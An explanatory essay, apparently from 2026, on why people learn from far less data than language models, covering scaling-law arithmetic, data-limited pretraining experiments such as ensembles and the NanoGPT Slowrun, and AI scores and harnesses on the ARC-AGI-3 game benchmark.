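How much data the senses add depends on whether it is counted in tokens or bits. Dwarkesh Patel's essay estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting sensory input, so DeepSeek's model has received a few hundred to a few thousand times as much. In bits, however, a 12-year-old has received nearly four times as much data as the model. An eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, and a child that age has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which makes about 2,000 trillion bits. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens contain about 530 trillion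 bits, at 16 bits per token.

However, the count in bits overstates how much people can learn from their senses, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. A wall looks much the same from one second to the next. The essay also gives a good counterexample: people born blind or deaf may lack skills that depend on the missing sense, but their general intelligence is no lower. Vision supplies by far the most sensory data in any such count, so if the volume of data explained human intelligence, blind people should be at an enormous disadvantage.

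The example does not show that experience of the physical world is unimportant, since a blind child still handles cups, bumps into tables and hears where voices come from. Perhaps any one rich sense is enough. The essay also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This may be right, but the essay gives no count of the signs that a deaf child sees.

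Tests so far have found that current training methods get little from images when text is scarce. BabyLM had a separate track for models that learned from text and images, with 2.9 million images available, and no entry ever beat the organisers' own baseline models. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that entrants struggled to combine vision and language efficiently. But half of the words in the track's training text were captions for photographs, which are very different from a parent talking about the cup in a child's hand. Children may well get more from what they see than these models got from images.

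### Children who act and ask

Children also choose much of their own experience. They crawl towards a toy and put it in their mouths, or point at the dog and look at an adult until somebody says "dog". Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues made this central to their 2025 account of how children learn language. They argue that children learn faster because of how they learn from information, rather than how much of it they receive. Learning to walk or to follow another person's gaze gives a child new kinds of experience. A model in pretraining gets the next passage of text whether or not it is ready to learn from it.

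Models do act during post-training, though developers choose what the models practise. Frank thinks this kind of interaction is probably why ChatGPT responds so appropriately in conversation.

It is difficult to test how much of the human advantage comes from interaction. BabyLM had a track that let models learn from another model's feedback, and no entry did better than the best models in the Strict track, which learned from text alone. But corrections from another program are a poor substitute for interaction with a parent, so this result is weak evidence about children.

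Adults often simplify what they say to children and talk about things the child can see. If the simpler language were the main reason this speech helps children learn, models should learn better from it too. But GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or of Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across other studies. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, adults rarely speak directly to young children, but the children still learn the language. However, studies of children learning English find that speech addressed to them matters more than speech they overhear.

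BabyLM's best support for active learning comes from experiments with the order of the training text. Entrants have often arranged it from easy to hard, for example by sentence length, but this has not reliably helped. Choosing the next material based on what is currently difficult for the model has had more effect. This is closer to a child asking about the one object in the room they can't name. Two of the 2025 winners did something similar by hiding easily guessed words less often, but they did not beat GPT-BERT's score on BLiMP.

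## Training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing

Developers have had little reason to make models learn from less text. Web text costs them very little compared with chips and electricity, so they tuned their training methods to save computing. Part of the gap between children and models may therefore come from this choice, which developers could reverse by using more computing to train on less text.

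Developers may soon have to train models on a limited amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Several teams have now tested how far more computing can make up for a shortage of text.

### How much text a larger model saves

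The simplest way to use more computing is to train a larger model. Researchers judge the result by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model with a loss of 3.4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, since e^3.4 is about 30.

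In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla formula after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A, B, α and β are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results.

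Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that larger models cannot close the gap with people. The argument starts from a model that gets the lowest possible loss for its computing budget. Training costs are roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The larger size reduces A/N^α by about α percent, and the missing text increases B/D^β by about β percent. At the best split between size and text, the two effects cancel out:

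α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size part of the loss is then β/α times the text part, and together they come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size part. It can therefore reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, at which the text part alone is as large as both parts were before:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less text. Those exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the model needs about 7.1 times less text. Patel rounds this factor to 10 and compares it with a human lead of thousands to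 millions of times, or about 120,000 times when comparing an 18-year-old with DeepSeek's model. He concludes that people must be on a different curve.

The corrected formula also gives a rough idea of how well a model could do with only as much text as a person gets. An infinitely large model trained on 280 million tokens would only match an ordinary model with about 80 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, and models of that size have trouble writing a coherent page.

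The argument's assumption about the ratio of text to parameters matters more than the exact exponents. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, but developers often train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a saving of about 180 times instead of 7, because most of the avoidable loss comes from the model's small size. Developers of such models are thus deliberately using some of the text as a substitute for parameters. Even so, a saving of 180 times is far below 120,000.

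### Trusting the formula outside its range

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person hears and reads fewer tokens than any of those models was trained on, and the brain has far more connections than the models had parameters. If each connection counts as one parameter, an 18-year-old has heard or read about two tokens for every million parameters.

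The formula already fails much closer to home. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. Nobody knows why. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more general fault in two large sets of training runs. The Chinchilla formula treats size and text as independent, and its errors grow where one is large and the other small. Videau and colleagues corrected most of this by raising the sum of the two parts to a power k:

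L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The extra power, k, does not change Patel's calculation, because the best split satisfies the same condition and k cancels out when the two losses are set equal. But the exponents do change, and across all the fits that Videau and colleagues report, with and without k, the saving from an infinitely large model ranges from 2.6 to 14 times. Patel was therefore right that different constants would not justify relying on size alone. However, these fits all describe a standard way of training, so they cannot show what a different way would achieve.

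### Whether the brain's size explains the human lead

Knoche, in the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, puts more weight on network size. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest current models. Developers have limited computing, so they balance the size of a model against the amount of text they train it on. Evolution would have favoured very large networks that learn as much as possible from little experience, because animals have little time to learn. Knoche thinks this is part of why people look efficient.

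By the corrected formula, a model 15 times larger than the best size for its budget needs only about a quarter of the text. One reader of the post objected on these grounds and quoted Patel's argument. The objection is right about size, but Knoche counts size as only one of several causes, which also include prior knowledge, sensory data, and the ability to plan with an internal model of the world. It is also unclear how many parameters a connection in the brain corresponds to. In one study Knoche cites, researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single brain cell.

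Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post disputes, agrees that the story of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong. He points out that people keep learning throughout life, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Knoche expects most remaining improvements in sample efficiency to require more computing, while Byrnes expects a much better algorithm that could learn from scratch on something like one gaming computer.

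Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes training a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to extreme levels. The model would perform badly until late in training and then, if the idea is right, settle on solutions that generalise as people do. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" to be correct, and testing it would be very expensive.

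### Stronger regularisation and groups of models

Smaller experiments have already shown that a different training recipe changes the curve. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat less than a person takes in by 18, with no limit on computing. They first tried the usual methods, which soon stopped helping. Repeating the text lowered the loss at first, but after too many passes the model began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text, a problem called overfitting. Larger models overfitted too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with these methods was about 3.75.

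The first remedy was stronger regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this change, each increase in model size lowered the loss, and the exponent for size was 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. They estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

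They did better still by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same text but start from different random weights and see the text in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a single network tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in its data, and which ones it learns depends on chance. Large ensembles worked best when each model overfitted a little, with twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single model. Apparently the models' mistakes differed enough to average out.

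The best single model was 2.1 times as data-efficient as the usual recipe, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75 times as data-efficient. Kim and colleagues' headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra computing through distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. Eight 300-million-parameter models generated new text, and a fresh model of the same size learned from a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling a single model into a fresh one of the same design also produced better predictions than the first model's. A developer would therefore do most of the extra computing once, during training,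 rather than every time somebody uses the model.

The methods also helped a model already trained on general text. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They report this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble. About half of its gain over an ordinary run on 4 billion tokens came from repeating the text and from better settings, such as smaller batches, and the 73-billion-token run used neither.

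### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) made the question a public contest. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main track has almost no limit on computing, though Q Labs initially suggested a ceiling of 64 high-end chips for a week. The first entry, on 26 February 2026, was a single model that took 47 minutes and about $12 to train.

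| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters | 3.402 | |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some of their layers more often | 3.045 | 10 |
| 31 March | Twenty models, with their probabilities averaged | 3.024 | |
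| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | about 12 |
| June | Many saved copies from a few training runs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The best entry's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens, compared with 30 for the first entry. Three weeks into the contest, Q Labs announced the multiplier of 10 for a group of models totaling 18 billion parameters.

Much of the improvement came from more computing. The twenty models of 31 March took about 1,470 chip-hours, more than 200 times as many as the first entry. Better methods also contributed. In a separate track limited to one hour on eight chips, the best loss by 26 April was 3.195, lower than the eight-model ensemble of 27 February had achieved in almost seven hours.

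*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the June figure. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026, still calls that method the contest's official solution. Training many models from scratch is wasteful, so Mandal and colleagues start only a few. During each run, they repeatedly raise the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution, lower it again so that the model settles, and save a copy. Each new copy learns from the text and from the probabilities that the previous copy assigned to every possible next token. Finally, a program decides how much each copy counts in the average, using a small sample of text that no copy has trained on.

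With this method, 56 passes through the text matched an ensemble that had used 256. The data-efficiency multiplier was about 12 at 256 passes and 12.9 at 960, so nearly four times as much training improved it by less than a tenth. On three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, the largest run had a multiplier of 16, which suggests that the lower loss comes with useful improvements.

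These multipliers count only distinct text, whereas estimates of what a child hears also count repetition. Over 960 passes, the models together processed 96 billion tokens, more than 70 times the roughly 1.3 billion that a standard run needs for the same result. The extra processing is worthwhile for a developer who has run out of text, but it makes the model's learning less like a child's.

Byrnes makes a similar objection in reply to Knoche. People take in little else while they go over a memory, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes therefore regards repeated passes as useful engineering that has little bearing on why people learn from less data. The distinction is a good one, but replay could still be part of the explanation if people sometimes learn more from a minute spent on an old memory than from a minute of new experience.

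### Cellular automata and rewritten documents

Another idea is to train a model on data that contains no language before training it on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates this data with a grid of cells, each of which holds one of a few symbols. A small network with random weights acts as the rule that updates every cell from its neighbours. The researchers run the grid for a number of steps, discard patterns that are too simple, and turn the rest into sequences of tokens. Since each sequence has its own rule, a model can predict it only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. The researchers hope this skill carries over to text.

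In the largest experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 164 million of these tokens before training on ordinary text. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 5.7% lower than without the first stage. According to Knoche, this first stage also worked better than one that used ten times as many tokens of real web text.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then made the random numbers that initially represent each token much smaller. Both models improved, but the one without the extra stage improved more, and the difference between them disappeared. Most of the original gain had therefore depended on poor initial values.

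Stern and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed amount of computing when only 100 million tokens of real text were available. Repeating the text gave a lower loss than any artificial material they tried, including sequences of nested brackets and cellular automata. Adding a first stage of artificial material on top of the ordinary training did help with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting numbers, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also lost most of what they had learned in the first stage. Mixing the two kinds of material throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

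Artificial text works better when it comes from real text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds pairs of similar documents in a collection and trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other. The model then writes new documents on the same subjects from different angles, and a second model trains on a mixture of the old and new documents. The reasoning is that ordinary training treats each document separately and misses what related documents have in common.

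Knoche reports that models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained this way on up to a trillion tokens, beat models trained by repeating the original text. At best, the method delivered about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. If every doubling of text helps equally, that matches the gain from about six times as much text. However, the method relies on an outside embedding model to find the similar documents, so it does not start entirely from scratch.

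### From 100 million tokens to trillions

Progress in the Slowrun was fast at first but has slowed. The loss fell by 0.36 in the first three weeks, by 0.04 in the next five, and by 0.01 from then until June. The multiplier rose by 29% between March and June. Kim and colleagues reported a measured multiplier of 3.75 in September 2025, but they used a different baseline and twice as much text, so the increase from 3.75 to 10 can't be read as six months of progress on the same task.

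No published experiment has shown that these gains hold for the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and found a similar multiplier each time. Their fitted curves suggest the multiplier would persist with more text, but DeepSeek used 20,000 times as much as their largest test. Q Labs also calls the behaviour at larger scales an open question. The benefit from cellular automata vanished after only a tenfold increase in text, so gains at small scales may not last. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is more encouraging because it still worked at a trillion tokens, within a factor of about 30 of the amount used to train the leading open models.

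A small contest has already changed how companies train large models. Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights, came out of an earlier contest to train small models as fast as possible and is now used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. But Muon saves computing, which every developer wants, whereas the Slowrun methods use more of it.

If the full multiplier of 12.9 carried over, DeepSeek could have used about 2.6 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, but that is still about 9,000 times what an 18-year-old has heard and read. A leading developer cannot yet multiply the computing for its largest training run by 200, as this would require. Even if its computing budget grew fourfold every year, it would need almost four years to get there.

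Milder versions are practical today. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on the same text up to four times worked nearly as well as training on fresh text, and Mandal and colleagues found that their method's advantage was largest at small and medium numbers of passes. A developer short of good text in one field, such as medicine or law, could use both repeated passes and Mandal and colleagues' method without waiting for more chips.

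## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a trained model learns something new during a session. It consists of 135 small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The leading language models scored below 1% at launch, but by September one had scored 99.9%.

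### The games and the people who tested them

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help.

The designers wanted the games to require reasoning but very little learned knowledge. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists what they assume every player understands: objects persist and collide, things can fall or bounce, shapes can be symmetrical or have holes, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The first level introduces the basic controls and later levels combine several rules, so a player who learned nothing from the early levels will get stuck.

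The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill at puzzles. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at a game, and a typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that each game passed this test, and many people who try a game fail to finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder than the public ones.

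### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for as long as it likes at no cost to its score. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the AI took, then

level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves. An AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to get a good score by trying everything. Official runs are harsher because the foundation stops the AI after five times the baseline, so the AI that needed 100 moves would have to stop at 50 and would score nothing.

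A level's score cannot exceed 115%, which prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for many poor levels. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average across all games.

The baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Since the launch, ARC Prize has replaced it with the median player among those who completed the level, explaining that luck had too much influence on the old baseline. In at least one game, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route.

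An AI that scores 100% has therefore done about as well on every level as the median person who completed it. The average person scores much lower, because most people get stuck somewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate fits the completion rate of 42%. So an AI that scores 60% may already be better at these games than most people.

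### Scores from March to November 2026

All scores below are for private games. The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface. The last column gives the highest listed score for models also tested with their maker's own memory tools, or whose listing does not specify the set-up.

| Model | Time of test (2026) | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
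| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 1.5%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before. The highest scores from October and November are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard scores for the same models are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

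Smaller models are still far behind. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, both from October. Inkling 2 Small, tested in November, scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which uses static puzzles instead of games.

Before the launch, the foundation predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, since an AI might need many more moves than a person to explore a game, even if it could finish it. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory tools, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run scored 98.6%, so these figures cover nearly all the levels.

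ARC Prize now describes leading models as close to all-or-nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many moves as a person. The prediction still holds for brute-force search programs.

The human baseline may overstate how many moves people need. The testers had 90 minutes for a whole session and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had an incentive to save time even if it meant making extra moves. An AI can think at length before each move. However, Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory tools when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", which suggests that long deliberation explains little of its lead.

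### Why memory between moves mattered

In the standard set-up, the model makes one move at a time. The software keeps any notes the model writes in its reply and includes them in later turns, but deletes the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again every turn, with access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them.

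The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit. In a long game, the model therefore no longer had a record of its first experiments.

OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it already used in ChatGPT. The first kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised older parts of the session instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score was measured on the harder private games.

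ARC Prize later tested Astra on the private games with both the standard set-up and OpenAI's, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with OpenAI's memory tools and no reasoning effort than with the standard set-up and maximum effort.

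Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different set-ups. With the standard set-up for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

The foundation defends its standard set-up on the grounds that it gives every company the same test, and believes a truly general AI should pass with only the notes it chooses to keep. But François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, also accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out only software that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contains knowledge about its format.

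The scores with memory are better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard scores partly measure how well a model can leave itself instructions when it will remember nothing else, which people rarely have to do.

Chollet's distinction between general and custom software matters because custom software can make a model look much more adaptable than it is. Researchers at Duke University wrote software for a few public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the software.

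*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a more general method in July. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% this way. That is less impressive than Astra's score, because they played the easier public games. Zeng and colleagues also used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Still, Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the private games in the standard test, so models before Astra probably already had some of the ability.

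### How Astra works out a game

Earlier models often noticed what a key did but did not understand what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key rotated a bucket and that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the bucket and then paint the target pattern.

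The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves acting on that mistake. Sometimes a model won a level by luck and learned the wrong lesson. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on how clicking really worked, and the model never recovered.

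Astra turned what it saw into short symbolic notes. In a game with parts that lengthen and shorten, it recorded the level, the rotation of the hub and the length of each part. It wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. It also listed the coordinates of each operation's button. The notes amount to a small model of the game, which Astra could use to work out the result of several moves before making any of them.

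Opus 5 did this before Astra. It translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models' notes.

When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, or even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a separate test.

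The notes cannot fully explain the 99.9%, because with OpenAI's memory tools Astra also carries over reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Gary Marcus has long criticized language models and has campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. He calls the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but also says that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

### The cost of a game

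Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finished the private games as often as the public ones, each finished game would cost about $35, which would make Astra roughly ten times as expensive. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the private games are harder and people would finish fewer of them.

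Better memory made Astra cheaper to run and more successful. The best run with the standard set-up cost $26,098, and one at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, because the model had to work out the same things repeatedly.

A tester's fee pays mostly for time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at household electricity prices. People clearly use far less energy than Astra, but comparing that figure with Astra's $342 does not give a fair ratio, because the $342 is OpenAI's selling price, which also has to cover chips and staff.

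Cheaper systems are already fairly good. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 contest, within a nine-hour limit. The agent tests theories in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. Its weights do not change while it plays. Frieder built the system for this contest, though, so its score is not comparable with that of a general model that ARC Prize tests without preparation.

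### What people bring to a new game

How quickly people learn a new game depends heavily on what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simple game containing familiar objects, such as ladders to climb and a key to collect. People who had never played it finished in under two minutes. They already knew that ladders are for climbing and that a key is probably worth collecting, so they had little to find out by trial and error.

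The researchers then changed how the game looked but kept its rules and layout. In some versions, plain patches of colour replaced the familiar objects. In others, it was hard to tell objects from the background, or things that worked alike no longer looked alike. People took more than 20 minutes when enough of these cues were gone. They were equally intelligent in both cases, so the difference in time came from how much of their experience they could use.

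ARC-AGI-3 removes some of these cues, such as recognisable keys and ladders, but it still has distinct objects that move, collide and fall in familiar ways. People can also see at a glance that a group of cells forms a shape, while the model receives the grid as text. People therefore benefit from years of handling objects and perhaps playing video games, while the model benefits from training on trillions of tokens, many of them about games and programming. Astra's result shows that a trained model can now learn a small new game in fewer moves than an experienced person. Action efficiency doesn't count what either learned beforehand, so it can't show which would learn faster from scratch.

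### Practice on similar games

The score also doesn't account for practice on similar games. Nobody can memorise the private games, but a developer could generate thousands like them and train a model on those. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in those puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few rules with the public ones, to make such practice less useful.

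The same suspicion arose about Claude Opus 5 in July, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

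Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less. Both could be right if practice on puzzle games teaches a skill that only partly carries over to unfamiliar ones. Similar tests of Astra on other private games would show how far its skill extends.

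Even a model that succeeded without special practice would have shown only that it can learn in a simple kind of world. The games are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a fixed goal, and the player finds out at once whether a level is complete. Outside the games, a new employee may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and a scientist may repeat an experiment and get a different result. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and does not regard Astra as an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than discovering rules a designer has already written.

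## Teaching a trained model new job skills

GPT-6 Astra learned small games within a session, without any change to its weights. But developers teach most job skills by training a model further, and people still seem to need far less material than models to learn these skills. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an educated adult can learn a new programming language without "100 different professors", but a pretrained model cannot. Dwarkesh Patel says that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

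The essay doesn't explain how it arrived at its figure of hundreds of experts. It cites job adverts from companies that supply training data. These adverts seek specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. They show how narrow the tasks are, but not how many of these people a model needs.

### How a model learns to draft a lease

Suppose a developer wants a model to draft commercial leases. Lawyers write realistic requests, including the emails and documents a client might send, and draft a good lease for each. The model trains on these leases the same way it trained on web text in pretraining. The lawyers also write a rubric, a checklist with items such as "names the right tenant". When the model practices writing its own leases, a second model usually grades the drafts against the rubric, because there are too many for lawyers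 to read.

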